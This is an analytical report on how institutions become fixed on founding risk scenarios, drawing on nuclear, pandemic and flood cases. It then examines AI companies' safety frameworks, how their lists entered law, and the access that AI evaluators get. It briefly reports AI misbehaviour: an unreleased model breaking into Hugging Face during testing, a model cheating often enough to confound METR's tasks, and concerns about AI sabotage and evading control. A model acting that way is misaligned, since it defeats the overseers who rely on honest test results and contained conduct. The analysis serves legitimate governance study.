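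| Threat-labelled budget | Not shown: industry resistance was the obstacle | Not shown: no money tied to a named threat | Partial: a board limited to influenza ran the follow-up work | Documented: BioShield money covers only listed threats |
| Outlier evidence set aside | Documented: no warning to other plants after Davis-Besse | Documented: a 15.7-metre estimate led to no added protection | Documented: nobody allocated Exercise Alice's actions | Partial: managers accepted the evidence, but a rescue order offset their cut |

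A budget tied to a named threat was central only in the stockpile case. The stockpile's managers also tried to act on the contrary evidence, whereas the NRC, TEPCO and the UK health department ignored it or postponed acting on it.

### How the mechanisms could reinforce one another

In theory, the four mechanisms form a loop. A budget for a named threat pays for exercises about that threat. Good results reassure the regulator, who then demands stronger proof from anyone warning of something else. Few warnings meet that standard, so the budget keeps funding the same kind of exercise. None of the four cases shows the whole loop, and the evidence is much better for some links than for others.

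The link from money to tests is mostly an inference. Nobody has shown, for example, that influenza funding determined the design of Exercise Cygnus. The clearest connection is in US emergency planning in general, where one federal document, the National Preparedness Goal, sets priorities for grants, training and exercises across the country, according to the US research organisation CNA (2026). Preparation for a threat missing from that document could lose all three. But this shows only that money and tests can have a common source, not that one determines the other.

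There is better evidence that tests reassure people, since Matt Hancock took comfort from Cygnus despite its poor results.

Fukushima provides the best evidence that confident officials demand more proof of danger. NAIIC described the regulators' reluctance to question their own assurances and TEPCO's inconsistent treatment of probability. TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was too unlikely to require action, but it also postponed protective measures on the ground that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to use in a safety assessment. TEPCO therefore held evidence of safety to a lower standard than evidence of danger. But NAIIC did not trace this attitude to successful drills, and TEPCO could have adopted it simply to avoid lawsuits and refits.

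The last link, from rejected warnings to an unchanged budget, fits the stockpile only loosely. From 2007 on, officials had evidence against the large vaccine orders, yet the orders grew. Fear of looking weak on terrorism and worry about losing the supplier explain the growth better than a high standard of proof does.

In 2017, UK ministers asked for more varied pandemic scenarios, but the request achieved little because officials did not follow it up. This suggests that the steps in the loop are not tightly linked, since breaking a tightly linked loop at one point should have helped.

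### Different causes need different remedies

UK planning became fixed on influenza even though no powerful industry defended that focus. Making the regulator independent of companies, Japan's main reform after Fukushima, would have done little for the UK, where the dependence was between governments. Hallett found that the administrations in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland essentially copied the UK government's method of assessing risk. The four governments' apparent agreement about the danger therefore rested on one analysis. Scotland produced its own assessment in 2018, but officials mostly replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the UK document, and Northern Ireland did not update its version between 2013 and January 2020.

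The stockpile's problem was mostly a lack of money. A larger budget could have paid for masks without anyone changing their mind about anthrax. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the most urgent step was to give operators a new instruction, which would have cost very little.

### Austerity, cost, secrecy and scientific consensus

British governments cut many public budgets after 2010, and Hallett found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity before Covid-19. In Northern Ireland, the health department recorded in its 2018–19 risk register that the sector might be unable to cope with an emergency. The inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about it. Austerity is a good explanation for the shortage of staff and beds, but not for why the planning that officials could afford concentrated on influenza. It may also have made that focus harder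 to change, since an overstretched department has little time to rethink an old plan.

Cost is a stronger explanation at Fukushima, where closing the plant or building a seawall would have been very expensive. It is a weaker one where the first step was cheap, such as sending a notice to reactor operators or writing a briefing paper on South Korea. In Pierson's account of path dependence, delay raises the cost of change, so the later cost does not fully excuse an institution that put off a change when it was cheap.

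Secrecy made outside criticism harder. The UK classified its full risk assessments, although it published a shorter version from 2008. NISA did not publish its evaluations of Fukushima's tsunami defences or keep records of them, so outsiders could not know the true situation, according to NAIIC. But secrecy cannot explain why people who had the information failed to use it.

The best defence of the British planners is that they followed honest scientific advice, and Hallett accepted that it was rational to include both of their disease scenarios. But even if scientists agree that influenza is the greatest danger, it doesn't follow that one plan will work for every pandemic. Scientific consensus explains less about Fukushima, where scientists disagreed about the earthquake forecast, and Three Mile Island, where the 1974 study had already weakened the case for focusing on large pipe breaks.

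### South Korea and Taiwan after one bad outbreak

A regime built on a single past event can work very well if the next event resembles it. In 2015 a businessman brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East. The virus spread mainly in hospitals, and 5 of the 186 patients infected 153 others. Devpolicy Blog (2020) reports that approving a test took about 80 days, while cases multiplied. South Korea then passed rules that let officials authorise test kits quickly in an emergency.

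In *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (2022), HyunJung Kim compared these rules with their American equivalent, which grew out of the anthrax letters. Both countries authorised Covid-19 test kits on 4 February 2020. By 25 February, South Korea had tested more than 35,000 people and the United States only 425, according to figures Kim quotes from a congressional hearing. Kim attributes the gap to Korean officials having built their system to find infected people, while American officials had built theirs to distribute medicine after an attack.

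The gap had other causes too. The first American kits were faulty, and a large outbreak in the city of Daegu gave South Korea more people to test. But the other half of Kim's comparison, on vaccines, supports the explanation that each country did better at the task it had learned from its founding event. South Korea's emergency rules covered only medical devices such as test kits, and the government did not extend them to vaccines and drugs until March 2021. South Korea was slow to authorise the Covid-19 vaccines, which the United States approved promptly.

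Taiwan had a similar advantage. It set up a national command centre for epidemics in 2004, the year after SARS, and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020. Its early success was not all due to SARS, because as an island it could control its borders more easily than most countries.

South Korea and Taiwan show that preparing for a fixed scenario is not always harmful. They are weaker evidence that institutions escape their founding events, because both countries were still preparing for the kind of disease that had hurt them. South Korea's planners were partly lucky that the next pandemic was another coronavirus. Their test kits would have been less useful in an anthrax attack, and the American system would have been better suited to one.

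### The Dutch change their flood standards

In 1953 a North Sea flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The government responded by setting strict dike standards based on how high the water might rise. It replaced those standards in 2017, although there had been no other disaster on that scale.

Under the old standards, each ring of dikes had to withstand a water level with a stated chance of occurring, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 10,000 a year. The new standards limit the chance that a dike will fail for any reason. They apply to more than 200 sections and range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year, according to the trade publication Dutch Water Sector. This matters because a dike can be tall enough and still collapse, as some canal walls did in New Orleans.

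The new standards also take account of the damage a flood would do. Suppose a breach would kill 10 people in a rural area and 1,000 in a city. If both dikes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the expected deaths are:

Rural area: 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 a year

City: 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 a year

To reduce the city's expected deaths to the rural level, engineers would have to cut its chance of a breach to 1 in 1,000,000. The real standards are more complicated. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, a guide by the Dutch expert network ENW, covers cost-benefit analysis, the risk of a single flood killing many people, and a basic level of protection that limits each resident's chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year.

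The change came mainly because the dikes protected more people and more valuable property than in 1953, according to the Delta Programme, the government's long-term flood protection plan. Researchers had also learned more about how dikes fail. Serious river floods in 1993 and 1995 had already led the government to give rivers more room, and in 2008 a national commission called for higher standards. Officials began work on the new standards in 2010, and the Senate approved them unanimously in 2016 (*Delta Decision on Flood Risk Management legally embedded*, 2016).

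The change was expensive. Many of the new standards were stricter, and *Towards Improved Flood Defences* describes the resulting construction programme as the country's largest water safety project since the one after the 1953 flood. The Dutch also kept their basic strategy of holding water back with dikes, so they changed how they measure the danger more than how they respond to it. No flood like the one in 1953 has tested the result.

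### The US moves away from 15 scenarios

American emergency planning shows almost the reverse of entrenchment, because its main threat has changed several times. According to CNA, civil defence began with nuclear attack, and planners turned to terrorism after September 2001, large natural disasters after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and public health during the 2009 influenza pandemic. CNA complains that planners have now dropped the original threat too completely, since the national framework has no separate scenario for a military attack by another state.

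But official language changed faster than spending. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) recounts that in 2003 President Bush told the new Department of Homeland Security to prepare for all hazards, natural or deliberate. In July 2005, a month before Katrina, GAO reported that the department had given state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to deal with terrorism.

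The department's planning was based on 15 national scenarios. Several involved terrorist attacks, and others natural disasters and pandemic influenza. An official chart, *HSPD-8* (2005), shows how planners used the scenarios to illustrate the tasks responders might face, then set out the capabilities that federal and local bodies should have. A capability is something responders must be able to do in many different emergencies, such as search and rescue. Planners already thought in terms of capabilities, but they derived them from a fixed list of events.

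After Katrina, Congress ordered a stronger system, and President Obama's directive followed in March 2011, more than five years after the storm. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* (2011) explains that the directive kept planning by capability but relied much less on the 15 scenarios. Officials used a national risk assessment to help choose 32 core capabilities. The paper cites a warning from Paul Davis, a defence analyst at the research organisation RAND, that planners who concentrate on specific scenarios can develop "a fixation on particular enemies, particular wars". Davis also thought that planners should choose what to prepare for within a budget, since nobody can prepare for everything.

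Broadening a law does not always change what an agency does. Kim found that Congress extended the emergency rules for medicines beyond terrorism after Katrina and again after the 2009 pandemic, but the rules' core purpose remained giving people medicine after exposure. One programme, covering 72 metropolitan areas, aims to deliver such medicine within 48 hours to everyone who needs it, and can use postal workers to deliver it after an anthrax attack. This is useful, but it would not have helped with testing in early 2020.

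### What planning for everything costs

A common complaint is that planning for every hazard spreads limited staff and money too thinly. Katharine Hammond made a version of this argument in defending the UK's approach to pandemic scenarios. According to Hallett, a board overseeing the next UK risk assessment also worried in 2017 that paying more attention to prevention would make the document less agile.

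The officials' concerns are reasonable, but they don't show how much broader planning would have cost. GAO found in 2005 that most capabilities apply to all kinds of emergency, and that special ones are needed mainly to prevent terrorist attacks. If so, adding a scenario costs less than starting a new programme, because much of the preparation overlaps. But the overlap has limits, as the UK's lack of mass contact tracing showed.

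The harm from vagueness is better documented. In its 2019 risk register, the Welsh Government replaced pandemic influenza with the general term "disruption event". Its scores suggested that it had become better at handling a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, later its most senior civil servant, admitted that the risks were too general and had probably given false assurance. The Congressional Research Service similarly criticized the published findings of the 2011 US risk assessment as seeming too broad to help anyone choose capabilities. A narrow scenario can leave out the disaster that happens, but readiness for it is much easier to test than readiness for a category that covers everything.

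In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to recommend ways to move away from all-hazards planning. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) gives efficiency and simplicity as reasons and does not argue that broad planning had spread capacity thin. It also calls for a national register that quantifies different risks. Britain's risk assessments did that for years while officials planned for influenza, so a register will not broaden planning unless officials use it to question their main scenario.

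In September 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency went further and redefined emergency management as the coordination of emergency services to protect life, property and continuity of operations (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The new definition does not mention mitigation or recovery, which were separate parts of the 2011 system. It may make the agency's job clearer, but it risks leaving others to do the work of preventing damage.

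### What cases of failure cannot prove

The four cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often these mechanisms cause disasters. Even if nine in ten failed institutions had narrow tests, nine in ten successful ones might have had them too. Fukushima can be partly compared with Onagawa and Tokai Daini, but the other cases have no comparison as close. Investigators also know what happened, so they search old files for warnings that came true and have less reason to count the ones that proved wrong. An inquiry into almost any disaster would probably find an earlier drill that had left it out. The four cases can show that a mechanism existed and how it worked, but not that an institution with the same features will probably fail.

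### When institutions changed in time

South Korea changed after an outbreak that was serious enough to embarrass the government but far smaller than Covid-19. Smaller disasters do not always lead to change. Britain's mild influenza pandemic in 2009 made its plans look good, and few people outside the industry had reason to notice Davis-Besse. The South Korean failures were obvious and legislators investigated them publicly, which helped. A special committee of the National Assembly held nine hearings, and the Assembly requested an official audit.

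In several of the successful cases, someone outside the responsible agency also pressed for change or supplied new evidence. Tokai Daini's owner began raising its walls after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. In the Netherlands, a national commission called for stricter standards, and parliament wrote them into law. The UK government, by contrast, did not commission an outside review of its national risk assessment until January 2021, a year into the pandemic. Outside pressure was less effective when nobody had to respond to it, as with the warnings to the NRC.

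The successful changes also came with a practical way to carry them out. South Korea needed only two new clauses in its medical device regulations to speed up test approval. The Dutch change required decades of construction, but the law requires the water authorities to assess their main flood defences every twelve years, report to the minister and strengthen any that fall short, as the regional authority HHNK explains in *Assessing safety*. These checks make it harder to leave a known weakness uncorrected, as the Corps did in New Orleans, though they would not reveal a mistake in the standards themselves.

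## AI risk lists in company frameworks, laws and budgets

The Dutch built their flood standards around the disaster of 1953, and South Korea built its testing rules around MERS. AI developers had no comparable disaster when they wrote the first frontier safety frameworks in 2023, so they based their founding scenarios on what they expected later models to do. They have often revised their risk lists since then, but governments have also begun writing similar lists into law.

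### Where the 2023 lists came from

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* compares the two. Both companies planned for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act on their own and resist shutdown. OpenAI also had a category for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, and promised to watch for catastrophic risks nobody had yet identified.

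The lists were similar partly because they had a common source. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, published the basic design for these policies in September 2023 and helped Anthropic write its own. It had also tested models from both companies before release. Governments named some of the same dangers that autumn. President Biden's executive order on AI covered weapons and cyberattacks, and the UK government asked developers about such policies before its AI Safety Summit in November.

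The federation judged at the time that existing models did not add to catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2026) later recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the policy, which it meant for risks that did not yet exist. Planners who work from a forecast are less likely to fixate on the details of one past disaster, but they may find it harder to tell when they are wrong, because the event they predicted may not have happened yet.

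Other companies soon adopted similar lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, but only two, from Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA, cover manipulation. The agreement on weapons may reflect a real consensus about the danger, or later companies may have copied the first few frameworks.

### What the companies added and dropped

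Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. The table shows the main changes to the risks that Anthropic and two other developers list.

| Framework and date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards; added AI research | The original level of self-replication did not justify them; faster AI research could outpace safety work |
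| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added help for state weapons programmes | To clarify when models need more than the existing safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion; narrowed autonomy to AI self-improvement | New criteria for the list; other measures suit persuasion better |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation | Its own research on how models manipulate people |
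| Anthropic, February 2026 | Added sabotage by AI; dropped radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | None for the removals |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Redefined its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon | To match the danger more closely |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Redefined its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold had proved hard to define |

The first row is good evidence against entrenchment, because Anthropic changed its policy without a disaster or an outside order. One of the company's founding scenarios was a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Thirteen months later, the company decided that its first threshold for this scenario had been too low and turned it into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

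The sabotage category was a response to how companies now use AI. Anthropic worries that a model working inside an AI company could manipulate the training of later models, or the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. That was a remote concern when models could only chat. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, calls this category "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

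Google DeepMind has mostly added risks to its framework. The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. Version 3.0, the latest in METR's comparison, covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind added manipulation about five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

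### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI adopted five criteria for the risks in its framework, The Decoder reports. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five. OpenAI put several other risks, including self-replication and attempts to get around safeguards, in a second group for further research.

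OpenAI put persuasion in neither group. It said it would handle the problem through rules on political use and by looking for misuse after release, and it still argues that this works better than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whom they reach, and testing the model alone can't measure those things. But monitoring after release can detect a campaign only once it has begun.

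According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new framework and its greater attention to new threats, while others raised concerns. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and warned that the company's official list of changes was incomplete.

The criteria matter more than the loss of one category, because they affect which risks can be added to the list later. A company can't set a useful threshold for a risk it can't measure, so "measurable" is a sensible requirement. But researchers are more likely to build good measures for risks already on the list. UK planners had a similar problem with new diseases, whose impact scientists could not estimate. OpenAI's research group is a partial remedy if someone develops the missing tests.

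The last criterion tends to exclude gradual harm. The Federation of American Scientists had already complained that the 2023 frameworks dealt poorly with "structural" risks, which build up from many AI systems used by many companies. It compared these risks to climate change, where no single company's emissions cause the damage.

### Anthropic's missing cyber category

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, note that the company gave no explanation. They suggest that it may have come to think cyber, radiological and nuclear risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also point out that cyber had never been a full category in the policy, only a capability "under active assessment".

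The timing was unfortunate, because cyberattack became the most urgent of the 2023 scenarios within months. In August OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

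But Anthropic did act on cyber risk. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its publicly available models block most cyber work, while approved security professionals can apply for fuller access. Two days after announcing that programme, the company began another to help defend power grids, water systems, transport networks and free software that many other programs depend on (Anthropic, 2026). It acknowledged that earlier work with partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

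Anthropic's conduct therefore adapted better than its list. Anthropic states in the policy that it covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. The list still matters because Anthropic must analyse each threat on it in a public report every three to six months and discuss the danger that remains after its safeguards. The board must also approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors. The policy requires none of this for cyber safeguards, so Anthropic could weaken them with less scrutiny.

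### How the lists entered law

Anthropic says the early frameworks helped inform legislation in California and New York, as well as the European Union's code of practice. The laws now also influence the frameworks, since they require companies to address risks they might prefer to leave out.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that sign must also look for other serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office can organise a revision of the code with companies and outside experts, which is slower than a board vote but does not require a new law.

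California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is harder to change. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, an AI system that evades control, or an AI system that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation is not on the list, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to add it. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

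New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, under an agreement to bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature first passed focused on weapons and on crimes that AI systems commit without meaningful human intervention. As with California's law, changing the act's definitions requires a new bill. American lawmakers have therefore made it harder to remove dangers from the list that companies chose in 2023 or to add new ones.

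OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU law, and it exists alongside the Preparedness Framework. It covers both loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped manipulation in 2025 and now covers it again because of the European code, but has done little about it so far. The document defines three tiers of capability each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

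Anthropic uses a separate document to meet legal requirements that go beyond its own policy. A law can therefore keep a risk under review after a company drops it. This is useful if the company was wrong to drop the risk, but if it was right, its staff must keep writing assessments of a danger that no longer deserves much attention, and a founding scenario can outlast the reasons for it.

### Where the money and staff go

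The British government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in 2023. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but it does work on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

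The US government set up its own AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. All three examples were on the 2023 lists. Much like OpenAI's "measurable", the word "demonstrable" favours dangers for which tests already exist.

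These figures come from the institutes' early years, and neither government appears to publish a breakdown of spending by threat. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether most of the money goes to biology, as most of the US stockpile's money went to anthrax and smallpox, or whether the institutes have moved staff as the dangers changed. The institutes' names are weak evidence of what they work on, because a renamed institute can keep doing the same work.

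Private grants have no reliable total for each threat either, because they are just as hard to sort. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, groups its grants into broad programmes such as AI and biosecurity. A grant to study how AI could help make a virus could fit in either programme, and a grant for general safety research may not be about any particular threat.

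Companies can move resources more easily than governments. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The system looks for several threats, namely data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, whereas US officials can spend BioShield money only on listed threats.

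The same freedom means that a company can withdraw resources quickly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have no budget or staffing records to check which account is right.

### A test from cryptography

In 2026 AI systems became good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures that even a quantum computer should not be able to forge. The attack halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next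 day. No one was using HAWK, so no system was at risk.

None of the three developers lists codebreaking as a risk category. It would most naturally count as a cyber risk, but Anthropic removed cyber from its policy five months before it reported the attack. The policy does mention automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research.

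OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closer. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. An attack on a widely used cipher might well qualify, but the attack on HAWK would not, however serious the mathematics, because no real system used it. A broken cipher would also need a different response from a software flaw, which a company can often fix in days. Replacing a cipher across the internet takes years, and in the meantime an enemy can store encrypted messages to read later.

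OpenAI and Anthropic had no risk category to guide their response to their cryptographic findings. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had also told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small group coordinating with it, but the statement did not announce a pause.

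This response was faster than most in the four cases. The UK health department, for example, had still not finished the cheap tasks from Exercise Alice four years later. But the response depended on two companies choosing to come forward and on an agency that already had the right experts. With a published threshold, other developers would have known when to restrict such findings and whom to tell. Outsiders could also have judged whether the companies had kept their commitments, which is hard when the findings are secret.

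### Whether frequent revision rules out entrenchment

Nine framework versions in under three years are hard to reconcile with lock-in to a founding scenario. AI developers have demoted one founding scenario, added sabotage and manipulation, and dropped risks they thought less important. The UK, by contrast, kept its 2011 influenza strategy for more than 14 years.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. Most of that framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for the new practices (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

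The scenarios that survived may not be entrenched either. A scenario is entrenched only if it stays on the list despite contrary evidence, and the evidence on cyberattack has strongly supported the 2023 forecast. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but it also says the tests do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Keeping a severe danger on the list is reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, but if no available test could justify removing it, it may stay there for a long time.

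Many of the revisions also did not change which risks were covered. Several of Anthropic's revisions changed definitions, reports or oversight, and one excluded certain employees from the list of potential thieves that its security must stop. Counting versions therefore overstates how often the company reconsidered which risks to prepare for.

The lists are also still easy to change, as the New Orleans levee plans were before construction began. AI developers could rewrite their lists easily in 2024, when few laws, tests or specialist teams depended on them. Their successors will find it harder, because statutes in two states, a European code and two government institutes are organised around much the same dangers.

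## AI evaluators' dependence on the companies they test

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. Developers do most of the testing for this themselves. Government institutes and nonprofit groups also test models, but they generally need the developer's consent to examine one before its release. Japan's nuclear regulator also relied on companies for much of its information, though it could at least order them to check their plants.

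### What each side needs

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of carrying it out. To find out, an evaluator needs a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply for most leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute made this point in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year. It also wanted to be able to train the model further and to talk regularly with the company's own testers about their methods and results.

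Testing uses a lot of computing power, which developers can provide by letting evaluators use their models for free. Evaluators also need permission to publish conclusions that rest on confidential information. They need staff who understand how companies train the newest models, and Elizabeth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, has said that it must compete directly with AI companies for these people.

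Developers want an assessment that outsiders will believe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic instead shows the material to evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions. It also needs evaluators in order to keep a promise to the government, having signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

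### Access terms at three evaluators

The British government founded its AI safety institute in 2023 without the power to demand access to models, and the institute tests them in cooperation with companies. Early on, it described a plan for three levels of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or up to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results were worrying, staff would spend another week or two probing the model by hand. The most serious cases would go to outside specialists and could take several more weeks.

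A company about to release a model may not want to wait that long. To save time, the institute wrote its methods and a draft report before the model arrived. It also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but did not yet know how to show that the two were similar enough.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through agreements with developers. It signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave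 it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing time, rules on redaction or a penalty for refusing access. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI can't order a company to fix the problems it finds.

METR publishes far more about its terms. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free access to the companies' models (METR). Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK institute, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

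METR's agreements with developers vary. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw written reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) says the two sides had an informal understanding that this review would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

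In spring 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's review of one of its risk reports altogether. By autumn, it instead had a contractual right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the October assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

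In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, according to Akinai's Japanese news article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (2026).

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Cooperation with companies | Agreements with five developers | Confidentiality agreements with developers |
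| Funding | British government | US government | Donations, some public money, free tokens from developers |
| Time and depth | Days to several weeks, ideally without safeguards | No minimum time announced; often reduced safeguards | Varies; eleven weeks for one Anthropic assessment |
| Control over reports | No terms in its early account | No terms in NIST's announcement | OpenAI could block some conclusions; Anthropic can redact |
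| If a company refuses | No power to compel when founded | No penalty announced | Can test the public version after release |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered Chinese models that anyone could download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. An evaluator shut out by OpenAI or Anthropic could still pay to use a released model, but it would have to work around the safeguards, could not see the company's internal data, and could start only after the public had the model.

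### Who designs the tests and sets the thresholds

Evaluators have more control over tests than over thresholds. The UK institute writes its own tests and did not want to reveal its full methods to companies. It also sought guarantees that the companies would not log its queries, since a company that kept them could train its next model on them, even by accident. But it had only begun to work out its own thresholds, and it wanted governments and companies to agree on a shared set.

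In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used its own software tasks but judged the danger partly by OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" level of AI self-improvement. The tasks also failed to give a reliable answer. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond its rivals, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

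When METR reviews a risk report, it starts from an argument the company wrote. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research well enough to cause a catastrophe. The model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

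The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and METR received only summaries of these conversations. The regulator at Hamaoka also saw only what the company had selected, but METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

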